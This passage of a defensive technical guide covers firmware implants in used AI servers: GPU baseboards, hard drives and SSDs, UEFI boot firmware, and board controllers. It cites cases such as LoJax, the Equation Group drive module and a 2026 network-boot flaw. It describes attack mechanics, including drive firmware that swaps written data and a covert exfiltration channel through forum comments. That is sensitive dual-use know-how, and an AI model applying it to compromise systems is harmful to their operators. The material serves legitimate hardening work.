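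Such code can steal or alter data while it runs, and security software that examines only the host's memory would miss it. A cold power cycle clears it from every GPU. If it reappears, something is probably loading it again, such as a program on the host's disk, a job script on shared storage or another compromised server. The operator should check those before suspecting the GPU's firmware.

A GPU reset may also clear the memory. On the H100, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the encryption keys and wipes memory before other devices can read it. The research describes this for confidential computing, so operators using ordinary mode should rely on removing power.

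### Cleaning and checking the baseboard

The operator should clean the BMC first, because the GPU baseboard's updates and most of its version numbers pass through it. The rest of the work can follow this order:

1. Keep the host from starting its old operating system, so that an intruder there cannot interfere with the GPUs during the work.
2. Record the HMC bundle version. On an eight-GPU Hopper board, treat any of the five affected versions as a sign that a former BMC administrator could have controlled the HMC.
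3. Install the current baseboard package with the force option, even if the versions already match. Wait for the background copies to finish, and check the log for parts that the tool skipped.
4. Remove mains power, then record the versions again.
5. Reimage the host with a trusted driver package, and read the driver's log as each GPU starts. If one of eight identical GPUs fails to load its GSP firmware, investigate that GPU and its slot.
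6. Compare the VBIOS versions and confidential computing settings of all eight GPUs. A difference may have an innocent cause, such as an earlier repair, but the seller should be able to explain it.
7. Ask for signed measurements from the GPUs and the baseboard's roots of trust, which are better evidence than version numbers.

If one GPU still behaves differently after these steps, replacing its module is safer than repeated updates. If the HMC is suspect and the operator can't read or rewrite its flash independently, the operator needs to replace the whole baseboard. Replacing a baseboard is expensive, so the operator should keep the update logs and both sets of version numbers to show the manufacturer.

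### The H20 dispute and built-in functions

The steps above would not detect an unwanted function that the manufacturer built in, because the manufacturer would sign the firmware, every unit would match the reference image, and all eight GPUs would match one another. China's dispute with NVIDIA is about functions of this kind, not implants added by an attacker.

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA sold in China under American export rules. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for it, and in July NVIDIA announced that sales would resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain what the regulator called the chip's "backdoor security risks" and to provide documents. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking, location and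 remote shutdown technologies in NVIDIA's chips.

The quoted statement includes no expert's name, no mechanism and no test of an H20. It also mentions calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. A bipartisan group had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The bill would require tracking technology and leave room for remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, which reposted a news report. A proposal to add such functions is not evidence that the H20 already had them, and it could equally suggest that lawmakers thought the chips lacked them.

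NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in August with the company post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that NVIDIA's chips contain any of the three. It argues that a secret control would give criminals and hostile states a target, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. The post distinguishes a control wired into the chip from optional software that the customer installs and controls. It offers no technical evidence that an outsider could check, and NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason to deny the claim.

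In January 2026, China limited imports of the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security among the possible reasons, along with support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining with Washington. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that by November, NVIDIA was selling few H200s in China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases. Trade policy could explain both the limits and the slow approvals, so neither is good evidence of a backdoor.

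#### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA has since made location checks a condition for some customers. It introduced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes earlier reporting on customer-installed software that estimates a GPU's location from its operating data and network delays. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the programme to become official NVIDIA partners, while it remained voluntary for others.

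On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, in order to detect chips smuggled into countries that are not allowed to buy them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering some AI data centres outside the United States.

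The tool is known software on the host, not a hidden function in the chip, so it does not contradict NVIDIA's denial. But it weakens the distinction in Reber's post, because a customer who must run the software to keep buying GPUs has limited control over it. An operator can find the tool in the host's system image and remove it by reimaging, but a cloud company covered by the requirement may not be allowed to remove it. Measuring network delays also requires an outside connection, so a covered company with an isolated cluster would need to agree with NVIDIA on how the rule applies.

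Isolation protects against a possible hidden function better than firmware checks do. A GPU that cannot reach an outside network cannot report its location or receive a shutdown command over that network. Isolation would not stop a function triggered by a date or by particular data, and testing cannot rule out such a function. An operator who considers that risk serious has to decide whether to trust the manufacturer at all, because replacing one genuine GPU with another would not help.

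## Checking drives and their controllers

The drives in an AI server hold the operating system, cached training data and often checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The host reads this data through a controller inside the drive, which finds each numbered block the host requests and sends it back. A controller with altered firmware could return different data, or store something other than what the host sent, and the host would receive a normal reply either way.

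Every program on the host has this limitation, including virus scanners and the tools investigators use to copy a disk. iTnews' *Hardware hack grants remote persistent password bypassing* reports that a modified drive can return errors to stop someone from copying all its data. A disk copy made through the controller is therefore good evidence about ordinary malware but not about the controller itself.

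### Where a hard drive keeps its firmware

Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, describe how one common hard drive starts:

1. The controller's processor runs a short program from read-only memory inside the chip.
2. This program loads a small boot firmware from a flash chip on the drive's circuit board.
3. The boot firmware prepares the hardware and loads the main firmware from a reserved area of the magnetic disk.
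4. The main firmware loads extra modules, such as a diagnostic menu, from the same area when it needs them.

The host cannot address the flash chip or the reserved area, so formatting and reimaging leave both unchanged.

### A working backdoor

The team set out to learn whether outsiders could put a backdoor in this drive using only public information and reverse engineering. In their scenario, ordinary malware takes over a computer, installs altered drive firmware with the manufacturer's update tool, and deletes itself from the operating system. The researchers also describe a customer who rents a server, alters its drive and returns it for the next customer.

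The altered firmware intercepts data between the drive's cache and the disk. The drive has already reported to the host that the write succeeded, so any delay is barely noticeable from the host. The firmware checks the start of each block for a particular byte sequence and, when it finds one, replaces the data before writing it.

An attacker could use the same method to watch for the operating system's login program and replace it with a version that accepts a secret password. Reimaging would not help, because the drive could also alter the new copy that the installer writes.

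To see whether a suspicious user could notice the backdoor, the team measured the drive's write speed 30 times with and without it. They bypassed the host's cache, which would have hidden any difference. The drive averaged 37.57 MB/s with the backdoor and 37.91 MB/s without, a difference of about 0.9%. Changing the cable caused larger variations, so a speed test is no use for finding an implant like this.

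Stealing data was harder. The physical drive's firmware became unstable when reading several blocks in a row, so the team tested the complete design on a simulated drive. The simulated server ran an ordinary web forum. An attacker posted a comment containing a hidden command, the drive replaced the comment's text with data from elsewhere on the disk, and the attacker opened the comment to read it.

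This channel needed no network connection of its own. It carried about 74 kilobytes per second, and the attacker could retrieve the server's password file in 40 seconds. Isolating a cluster blocks the internet version of the attack, but someone with an ordinary account who can save a file on the affected drive and read it back might be able to use the same method.

The project took about ten person-months. The researchers concluded that moderately funded criminals could do the same.

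Jeroen Domburg, a hardware hacker known as Sprite_tm, independently reached a similar result with a drive from another manufacturer. Hackaday (2013) reports that no datasheets were available for the controller, and that he accessed it through a debug port after finding the port's pin layout in a forum post. The controller had three processor cores, each with a different function.

Domburg used the altered drive to remotely set a login password on a web server that he had already compromised. He also had to flush the password file from the server's memory, because the server would otherwise have kept using the cached copy. Zaddach and colleagues note that he did not demonstrate data theft. Even so, two separate projects on different manufacturers' drives are strong evidence that hard drives of that period accepted altered firmware.

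### The NSA catalogue and the Equation Group

On 29 December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published an article about an internal NSA catalogue of hacking tools. One entry, IRATEMONK, describes a hard-drive firmware implant that took control by replacing the master boot record, the first block of code that older computers load from a disk.

Schneier on Security's *IRATEMONK* reproduces the entry. The entry covers desktops and laptops that boot from various Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung drives and have no RAID hardware, which combines several drives into one. The NSA could install the implant remotely or by intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer ("interdiction").

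The catalogue showed that the NSA claimed to have such a tool, but it contained no sample. Physical evidence came in February 2015 from the Russian security company Kaspersky, which had been studying a hacking group it called the Equation Group. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* describes two versions of a module that rewrites drive firmware. If their timestamps are genuine, the group compiled them in 2010 and 2013.

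The module installs the group's own firmware and gives its other tools access to hidden storage on the drive. Both survive formatting and reinstallation.

The 2010 version handles six categories of drive, and the 2013 version handles twelve. Western Digital and Seagate each appear in several categories, so there are fewer manufacturers than categories. The earlier version covers the same four brands as IRATEMONK. The later one adds Hitachi and Toshiba hard drives and some solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory, from Micron, OCZ and others. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, lists the total as more than a dozen brands.

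*The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK* (Sean, 2015), published on 17 February 2015 by a writer at the Finnish security company F-Secure, argues that the module and the catalogue entry are the same capability. The matching brands and method make this likely, although neither document proves it.

#### How rare it was

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group and estimated tens of thousands of infections over the group's history. It found the drive module on only "a few" of their machines. The module selected drives by serial number, and Kaspersky thought the group probably kept it for its most valuable targets. A company training a leading AI model might well be such a target.

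The true number could also be higher. Kaspersky found the installer, which runs on the host. If the attackers deleted the installer after use, antivirus software would have nothing to find, even though the drive was still infected.

In *Drive Firmware Security*, a later analysis of the 2010 installer, trulycrisp writes that public reports documented the installers but not the altered drive firmware. There is therefore strong evidence that attackers had a tool for rewriting drive firmware and used it on real victims, but much less evidence of what the firmware did afterwards. For BMCs, by contrast, researchers recovered and analysed the iLOBleed implant itself.

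#### What an attacker would need for another drive

Researchers disagree about how much work it takes to adapt an implant to a new drive model. Zaddach and colleagues expected it to take little within one manufacturer's range, since two drives from the same family were almost identical inside. Kaspersky stressed in a blog post that every model is different and that writing replacement firmware is slow and expensive.

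A hobbyist's experience with Western Digital and Hitachi drives was closer to Kaspersky's view. icode4.coffee's *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1* (2026) describes finding mostly old forum posts that were wrong or did not apply to the drive in question.

This obstacle is smaller for an attacker targeting an AI cluster, because operators usually buy many identical servers and one altered firmware could work in hundreds of drives. The catalogue entry itself is less relevant to these servers because they normally start through UEFI, a newer boot system that does not rely on the master boot record. With secure boot on, the host's boot firmware should also reject a boot program that the drive has changed.

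### Solid-state drives

AI servers mostly use SSDs connected through NVMe, a protocol for attaching storage to the PCIe bus. An NVMe drive transfers data by DMA, so the IOMMU settings that restrict a network card matter for drives too.

SSD firmware is also better protected than hard drive firmware was in 2013. Zaddach and colleagues had found signed firmware on some RAID controllers and USB sticks, but thought these were exceptions. In 2019, Meijer and van Gastel reported in *Self-encrypting deception* that every drive they studied had protection against unauthorised code, such as a signature check on updates.

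Their study covered SSDs that three manufacturers produced between 2014 and 2018. Its main subject was the drives' built-in encryption, but the researchers had to run their own code on several controllers to examine it. Three of the drives show how the protection changed:

| Drive | Released | Protection | How the researchers got past it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 | 2014 | Signed updates | A diagnostic command that could write anywhere in the controller's memory, and an open debug port | Host access for the command, physical access for the port |
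| Crucial MX300 | 2016 | Signed updates, debug port off, diagnostic commands locked with a signature | Editing the boot code in a small flash chip | Physical |
| SanDisk X600 | 2017 | Encrypted firmware, debug port off, signature check on the boot code | A flaw in the controller's read-only start-up program | Physical |

The MX100 result is the most worrying for a server with a previous user. Meijer and van Gastel did not build an implant, but they concluded that malware on the host could use the diagnostic command to infect the drive's firmware and survive a reinstallation.

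The manufacturer had closed that route on the MX300. The team found other memory bugs in the drive's firmware but could not use them to take control. Attacking the two newer drives required opening them and attaching equipment, which suits an attacker who intercepts a shipment better than one who has rented the server. The X600 flaw affects every controller of the same model, and the manufacturer presumably can't correct a read-only program in drives it has already sold.

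These were mostly consumer products, so the results do not apply directly to the enterprise drives in an AI server. Seagate said its enterprise self-encrypting drives, including NVMe models, had certified protections against the problems in the study. Its statement was published by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Meijer and van Gastel had not tested Seagate's drives.

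An operator should therefore ask the manufacturer about the exact model:

- Does the drive check its firmware's signature at every start, or only during an update?
- Does it refuse older versions with known flaws?
- Are diagnostic commands off outside the factory, or do they need a signed unlock?
- Is the debug port permanently disabled?
- Can the drive produce a signed measurement of its firmware?

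For a used drive, a "no" to the first or third question is the most serious answer, because an earlier user who controlled the host may have been able to exploit either weakness. The operator should also check whether the manufacturer's current security advisories apply to the installed version.

#### Storage that the host cannot see

An SSD contains more flash memory than it offers to the host. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so the controller spreads writes across the chips and uses the extra space, called over-provisioned space, to replace worn areas. When the host overwrites a block, the controller usually writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old copy in place until it needs the space.

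Altered firmware could use this space to store its own files or copies of the host's data. The Equation Group's module created similar hidden storage on its targets' drives. Measuring free space from the host would not reveal such storage, since the controller reports the drive's capacity.

The old copies can also weaken encryption. Meijer and van Gastel describe a drive that first stores its encryption key unprotected, then replaces it with a password-protected copy when the user sets a password. The unprotected copy may remain in the flash. The host's own disk encryption could have a similar problem if it keeps a password-protected key on the drive. After a password change, the old copy of that key might remain, and someone who knows the old password and can read the flash chips could unlock it. If the old password may have leaked, the operator should re-encrypt the drive with a new key.

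### What erasing a drive proves

The usual American standard for erasing drives is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the standards agency NIST as SP 800-88. The second revision replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It defines sanitisation as making access to the target data infeasible for a given level of effort, and it has three methods:

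- Clear protects against simple recovery methods, typically by overwriting the blocks that the host can address.
- Purge protects against laboratory recovery. It includes cryptographic erase, in which the drive destroys the key to its encrypted contents.
- Destroy makes the drive unusable as well.

The 2025 revision gives less detail on individual commands than the earlier one did. For everything except cryptographic erase, it now recommends following the industry standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard that the organisation has approved (NIST, 2025). The revision puts more weight on running a sanitisation programme. It also raises the question of whether to trust the vendor's implementation of clear and purge, according to NIST's bulletin *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*.

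A suspect drive's controller both performs the erase and reports the result. Its firmware could leave some data in place and still report success, as iLOBleed did with firmware updates it had blocked. An operator who then reads the drive and finds only zeros still relies on the controller, because it also handles the reads.

Even a perfect erase does not change a drive's firmware. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard states that the security concern is "the recorded data rather than the media itself". The guide protects a drive's previous owner from whoever receives it later, whereas a server's new owner needs protection from the previous owners. A certificate of sanitisation therefore shows that the seller erased its own data, but it is no evidence that the controller is clean.

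Erasing a used drive is still worthwhile because it removes leftover files and ordinary malware. A purge should also erase old copies of data in the spare flash, which overwriting from the host may miss.

### Encrypting on the host

Zaddach and colleagues recommended encryption as a way to depend less on the drive. The host encrypts every block before sending it, with a key that the drive never receives, so the drive's firmware can't read the data it stores. The trigger sequence in the team's backdoor would no longer work, because encryption turns an attacker's comment into apparently random bytes. The firmware also could not recognise the login program or replace it with a working alternative.

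The drive's built-in encryption does not give this protection. The controller encrypts and decrypts the data, so an implant can access the data before encryption. On the MX100, the researchers found that the encryption key did not depend on the user's password. After they altered the password check through the debug port, the drive unlocked with any password.

At the time of the study, Microsoft's BitLocker relied by default on the drive's own encryption if the drive supported it. Administrators should check that the operating system does the encryption itself.

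Host-side encryption still leaves an altered drive several options:

- It can attack files that the host has to read before it has the key, such as the boot program and sometimes the operating system's core. Secure boot should catch changes to these files if it covers all of them.
- It can damage data. Disk encryption commonly uses a mode called XTS, which keeps data secret but does not detect changes. Altering an encrypted block turns at least 16 bytes of the decrypted data into random values.
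- It can return an old version of a block. The old version decrypts correctly, so the drive might bring back a system file with a known flaw.
- It can record which blocks the host uses and when, which may show when training runs save their checkpoints.
- It can try to take the key from host memory by DMA. The researchers therefore counted this defence as complete only when a properly configured IOMMU restricts the drive.

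Checking the data on the host deals with the second and third options. For system files that do not change, Linux's dm-verity compares every block with a stored hash each time the host reads it. A single scan after installation is weaker, because an altered controller could return clean data during the scan and different data later. For checkpoints, the operator can record a hash when the training program saves the file, keep the hash on another machine, and check the file against it before loading.

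### Updating the firmware, starting without disks, or replacing the drives

Installing the manufacturer's current firmware closes known flaws, but an implant could fake the update just as it could fake an erase. NVMe drives can keep several firmware versions in numbered slots, and an update may write to only one of them. The command `nvme fw-log` lists the slots. An operator who wants to remove old firmware should write the new version to every writable slot and then disconnect mains power.

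For a stronger check of a hard drive, Zaddach and colleagues suggested using its read-only start-up program to control what the drive loads. This avoids relying on the suspect firmware, but it requires special access to the drive and knowledge of its particular controller.

Some operators load a server's operating system over the network into memory and use the local drives only for temporary files. A local drive then has no system files to alter, and each restart loads a fresh copy of the operating system. But the operator now has to trust the boot server, that server's drives and the network path, including any DPU that the image passes through. Signed images and secure boot reduce the risk of a tampered image. An NVMe drive that remains in the server can still attempt DMA, so it should be removed or restricted by the IOMMU.

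Moving data to shared storage has a similar limit. The researchers considered encrypted data on remote storage safe from this kind of drive attack only if the storage system could not use remote DMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory over the network. They named InfiniBand as one network that supports it. AI clusters often use InfiniBand or similar networks for their speed, so the operator should restrict which memory the storage servers can reach.

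The simplest approach for a used server is to replace both the boot drives and the data drives, because drives cost little compared with GPUs. The researchers point out that signed firmware does not rule out a substituted drive, and the NSA catalogue mentions interception. Buying the new drives from ordinary stock, without telling the seller which server they are for, makes them harder for an attacker to target.

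For a server with an unknown history, the work can follow this order:

1. List every drive's model, serial number and firmware version, and compare them with the labels on the drives.
2. Remove all the old drives. Do this before starting the host, if possible, so that they cannot attack it by DMA.
3. Install new drives, update every firmware slot and remove mains power.
4. Turn on secure boot and the IOMMU, and confirm that the IOMMU is restricting the drives.
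5. Install the operating system with encryption on the host and new keys.
6. Turn on dm-verity for system files, and start recording hashes of checkpoints.

An operator who cannot replace the drives should purge and update them, then use them only for encrypted data that the host can check. A drive that gives specific reason for suspicion, such as an update that never takes effect, should not go back into the server.

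Drives that carry data into an isolated cluster need the same care, because they can also carry instructions in and information out. Kaspersky found that the Equation Group's Fanny worm, created in 2008, did this with hidden storage on USB sticks. It collected details of computers without an internet connection and sent them to the attackers when someone plugged the stick into a connected machine. The worm ran on the computers and needed no change to the stick's firmware. Using each drive in one direction only, and destroying any drive that leaves the cluster, prevents drives from carrying information back to attackers.

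## Checking the host's boot firmware and the board's small controllers

The host's boot firmware is one of the best documented places for an implant. Investigators have recovered a boot firmware implant from a victim, along with the tools that apparently installed it, whereas the public evidence for drive implants is mostly their installers.

Almost all servers now use UEFI boot firmware. Wei, Keown and Zimmer (2023) note in *Decoding UEFI Firmware* that Arm servers and DPUs have adopted it too, so one AI server can contain several copies to check.

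Before starting the operating system, the firmware loads many small programs, called drivers, from its flash chip. If an attacker adds a driver to the chip, that driver runs at every start, before any security software, and can change the files the operating system is about to load.

### LoJax, an implant found on a real machine

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes the first UEFI implant found in use. ESET linked it with high confidence to Sednit, the hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe.

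The group copied the idea from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program that laptop makers build into boot firmware so that it survives reinstalling the operating system. LoJax added one unsigned driver to the flash chip. Each time the computer started, the driver wrote two files to the Windows disk and changed one letter in a Windows setting, which made Windows run one of the files. That program installed a small remote-access agent and then restored the setting, so a user had little chance of noticing the change.

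ESET traced the implant from altered copies of the LoJack agent, without knowing at first how they had arrived. Beside some of them it found three tools. One listed a computer's firmware details, another copied the flash chip to a file, and the third added the driver to the copy and wrote the result back to the chip. All three ran from Windows, using a signed driver from a free hardware utility. ESET then searched its customers' machines for the added driver with a firmware scanner and confirmed at least one infection. It does not know for certain how the tools reached the machine, but suspects that another Sednit program delivered them.

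The writing tool checked three write-protection settings and gave up if the newest was on. Intel chipsets have offered that protection since about 2008, but the boot firmware has to activate it, so the infected machine was either old or badly configured.

The host's secure boot would not have stopped LoJax, because it checks programs from outside the flash chip, such as the operating system's loader, but runs code already on the chip without checking it. ESET recommends a check that starts in the processor, such as Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013. With Boot Guard properly configured, the machine would not have started after LoJax changed the firmware. The external root of trust that NVIDIA lists for the DGX B300's boot firmware has a similar purpose.

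LoJax is strong evidence that attackers use boot firmware, but not that they have attacked AI servers. ESET's account concerns Windows computers, and the one confirmed infection relied on a tool customised for a single firmware image. An attacker would need a different payload for a Linux server. Some of the work is reusable, though. Sednit built part of its driver from code leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. A second UEFI implant, MosaicRegressor, became public in October 2020, according to Security Boulevard.

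### Ways to write to the flash chip or get past secure boot

An intruder with administrator rights on the host may no longer need a badly configured machine to alter its boot firmware. Several flaws concern system management mode, a processor mode with more privileges than the operating system. heise online's *AMI Aptio BIOS* describes one in AMI's boot firmware that apparently lets an attacker change the flash contents. Tom's Hardware's *Critical UEFI vulnerabilities found in Gigabyte motherboards* reports 2025 flaws that, according to CERT/CC, would allow an administrator to install hidden firmware implants. CSO's *New exploits can bypass Secure Boot and modern UEFI security protections* reports that in 2022 Binarly presented 12 flaws that defeated protections such as Intel's hardware-based BIOS Guard.

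Other flaws let an untrusted program past the host's secure boot without changing the program in the flash chip. They matter on a used server because the keys, lists and settings that secure boot uses are stored in flash, and reimaging mostly doesn't change them.

- **A leaked key.** Several manufacturers shipped products with a default AMI platform key, the key at the top of the host's secure boot settings, which they should have replaced. The key later leaked, so anyone with access to an affected machine can sign malicious code that it will accept. SecurityWeek reports that Binarly found hundreds of affected models, from makers that include Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro.
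- **Old signed programs.** CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) concerns old versions of shim, a small program that starts Linux. Their signatures are genuine, so the host keeps accepting them until someone updates its list of forbidden programs, the DBX.
- **A maintenance tool left in flash.** CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) warns that some firmware contains a command shell with direct access to memory. An attacker who can change the boot settings may be able to start it even with secure boot on. On the same day, AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026) published what appears to be its fix, in version 5.044 of its Aptio V firmware. Cisco lists fixed releases for its own servers.
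- **A hostile setting.** CERT/CC also describes signed programs that mishandle one of the host's boot variables. An attacker who changes the variable could run unsigned code at start-up and install malware that survives a reinstallation. Clearing the boot variables is therefore part of cleaning the host.

AI servers with NVIDIA's Grace processor may need an update too. A GIGABYTE server bulletin appears to list Grace boards under CVE-2025-58770, but its layout is ambiguous, so the operator should ask the manufacturer whether the flaw affects the exact board. AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 7.2 and lists Aptio V 5.041 as the fixed version.

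### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

CVE-2026-97631 is the most important recent flaw for a cluster that installs its servers over the network. It is in a driver that handles PXE, the usual method of network boot. The driver is part of EDK II, open-source code from the TianoCore project that AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and most other firmware suppliers build on.

During a network boot, the driver listens for ICMP messages, which report network errors, and copies each one into a 504-byte field. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), summarising TianoCore's advisory, reports that the code does not enforce that limit for either IPv4 or IPv6. A longer message overwrites the memory after the field. The attacker needs no password, only a way to send a message to the server's address during the network boot.

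The flaw's simplest result is a failed boot, but an attacker who knows the exact firmware version can run code with the highest privileges before secure boot has checked any part of the operating system. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that Google confirmed this in its laboratory by starting an unsigned operating system that secure boot should have blocked. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

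Press accounts disagree about whether the attack survives reimaging. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that neither a reinstallation nor a new drive would help, while Infobae reports that the malicious code runs only once. Infobae's account fits the flaw better, because the message corrupts working memory and changes nothing in flash. The code could still install something permanent during that one run. The flaw also remains until the operator updates the boot firmware, and each network reinstallation gives an attacker another chance to exploit it.

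Harper (2026) notes in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that an attacker has only a few moments during start-up and must tune the attack to the target. AI clusters ease both constraints because their servers are often identical and an operator may reinstall hundreds in one session. A compromised DPU that carries the boot traffic would be particularly well placed to send the message.

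Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google separately found the flaw with the help of AI models. They planned to disclose it in January 2027, but AMI publicly posted a proposed fix in September 2026 that revealed the faulty lines. TianoCore adopted the fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. No attacks were known at the time. Most reports say the error is 16 years old, but the later IlSoftware.it article traces it to April 2008, which makes it 18.

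The fix has to pass from TianoCore to the firmware supplier and then to the server's manufacturer. HPE and Supermicro have released updates for several models. According to *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*, Intel told Ars Technica that it knew of no affected product among those it still supports. Another company's server with an Intel processor may still be affected. Until a fix arrives, the operator should turn off network boot, or turn it on only for installations on a network that contains only the install server and the machines being installed.

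This code has had serious flaws before. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* disclosed nine in its IPv6 functions, and CERT/CC noted that attackers could use them only where network boot was on. An operator who does not need IPv6 to install servers can also turn off IPv6 for network boot.

### DMA before the operating system starts

A network card or drive with altered firmware can most easily attack the host during start-up, if the IOMMU is not yet active. The Hacker News' *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* (2025) describes boards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI whose firmware reported that DMA protection was on but had failed to switch on the IOMMU. On these boards, a malicious PCIe device could read or change host memory before the operating system loaded.

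SecurityWeek reports that Supermicro, AMI and Intel were not affected, and that more than a dozen other companies had not said whether they were. Most of the affected boards are for desktops and workstations, though the list includes ASRock's server division. The published attack requires someone to attach a device, but a card that arrived with an implant would already be attached. These boards showed the wrong setting on screen, so the operator needs the manufacturer's confirmation for the exact model.

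The IOMMU also needs updates. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) covers flaws in the IOMMU and other parts of AMD's server processors, which Supermicro fixes on its H11 to H14 boards with new boot firmware.

### Processor microcode

Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that carries out some of its instructions. Intel and AMD fix faults with signed patches, which the processor checks before accepting. The processor loses a patch at reset, so the boot firmware loads it again at every start from a copy in its flash chip. Linux may then load a newer patch from files on the system disk.

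If the signature check had a flaw, an administrator on the host could load a malicious microcode patch and change how the processor behaves. The patch is lost at reset, so to persist it would have to be loaded again from the boot flash, which reimaging does not touch, or from the operating system's files, which reimaging replaces. The operator should check both places and, after a cold power cycle, compare the revision Linux shows in `/proc/cpuinfo` with the manufacturer's list. The processor supplies that number itself, so a malicious patch might falsify it.

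### Cleaning and checking the boot firmware

The operator should clean the BMC first, because it can write to the boot flash. The remaining steps are:

1. Install the current boot firmware with the force option, and write the second copy. ESET warns that an update removes an implant like LoJax only if it rewrites the whole boot region of the chip, so ask the manufacturer whether it does.
2. Clear the boot variables, restore the secure boot keys and check the platform key against the manufacturer's. Then install the latest DBX.
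3. Remove mains power. Then confirm that the processor's own check of the boot firmware is active, using Boot Guard or AMD's equivalent, or that the external root of trust is checking it.
4. Start a trusted Linux system from removable media and run CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that tests whether the firmware has turned on the chip's write protections. A good result shows that the route is closed now. It doesn't show what happened while the server had older firmware.
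5. Copy the boot flash from that system and compare its programs with a reference image. This kind of scan found LoJax, but the copy passes through a machine that the implant may control. External equipment gives a more reliable copy.
6. Reimage the host, start it once without a network, shut it down, and examine the system disk on another machine. Files that the image did not contain, or settings that the first start does not explain, could come from an implant that writes to the disk as LoJax did.

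The last step would miss an implant that changes only memory. If the boot flash still differs from the reference image after a forced update, the operator should replace the motherboard or have the chip rewritten externally.

### The small controllers

The board's smaller chips are harder to check, mainly because their makers publish so little about them. There appears to be no public record of an implant found in use in any of these chips, but that is weak reassurance because few investigators look there. Laboratory attacks are on record, however. Moore's work on the platform management bus, for example, suggests that a power supply with altered firmware could attack the BMC.

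The table partly follows common server design, and the operator should confirm the signature column with the manufacturer.

| Part | Does it accept only signed updates? | What it could affect | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic (CPLD, FPGA) | The GPU baseboard's FPGA probably does. Small CPLDs often rely on the BMC to check the file. | Power, resets and, on some boards, write protection or the choice of flash chip | Version number; signed measurements for some FPGAs |
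| Power supplies | Varies by model | The server's power, and possibly the BMC | Version number; replacement |
| Retimers | Unclear | Traffic between the host and the GPUs | Version number for each position |
| PCIe switches | Probably on the GPU baseboard; unclear on the motherboard | Traffic of every device behind the switch | Version number; routing settings |
| Memory-module data chips | No | The size and timing that the boot firmware uses | Comparison of the contents; memory test |

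#### Programmable logic

On boards where a CPLD controls a flash chip's write protection, altering the CPLD's configuration could quietly allow changes to the BMC or boot firmware. The CPLD has no access to host memory, so an attacker would more often use it to support another implant than to steal data.

The operator can force an update and remove mains power, but afterwards the version number is usually the only evidence of what the chip contains. Some chips let an engineer read the configuration back through a programming port, while others block this to protect the design. If the port is blocked and the manufacturer offers no signed measurement, there is no practical way to check the contents.

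#### Power supplies

A power supply cannot read the host's memory, but it could shut the server down or deliver the wrong voltage, which might damage parts or cause errors. Checking power supply firmware is rarely worth the effort, because the units are cheap and slide out of the chassis. On a used server, the operator can replace them all with new units from ordinary stock and install the manufacturer's current firmware.

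#### Retimers and PCIe switches

The board's switches and retimers carry the data an attacker would want. A hostile switch could send a request from one device directly to another, bypassing the IOMMU. A retimer implant would be harder to build because the chip normally passes data on without interpreting most of it.

On the motherboard side of the DGX H100, the two external roots of trust are for the BMC and the boot firmware. The four PCIe switches and retimers on that side apparently have no external root of trust, so their only protection is their own checks, if they have any. The operator should ask the manufacturer what those checks are.

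Running `lspci -vvv` as root shows each switch's access control settings, including whether it sends requests between devices up to the IOMMU. The switch reports these settings itself. The only other information the operator has is version numbers. An operator with a specific reason to suspect one of these parts should replace the board that carries it.

#### Memory-module data chips

If the data chip on a memory module reports twice the module's real capacity, two addresses could lead to the same physical memory. An attacker might then read protected data through the second address.

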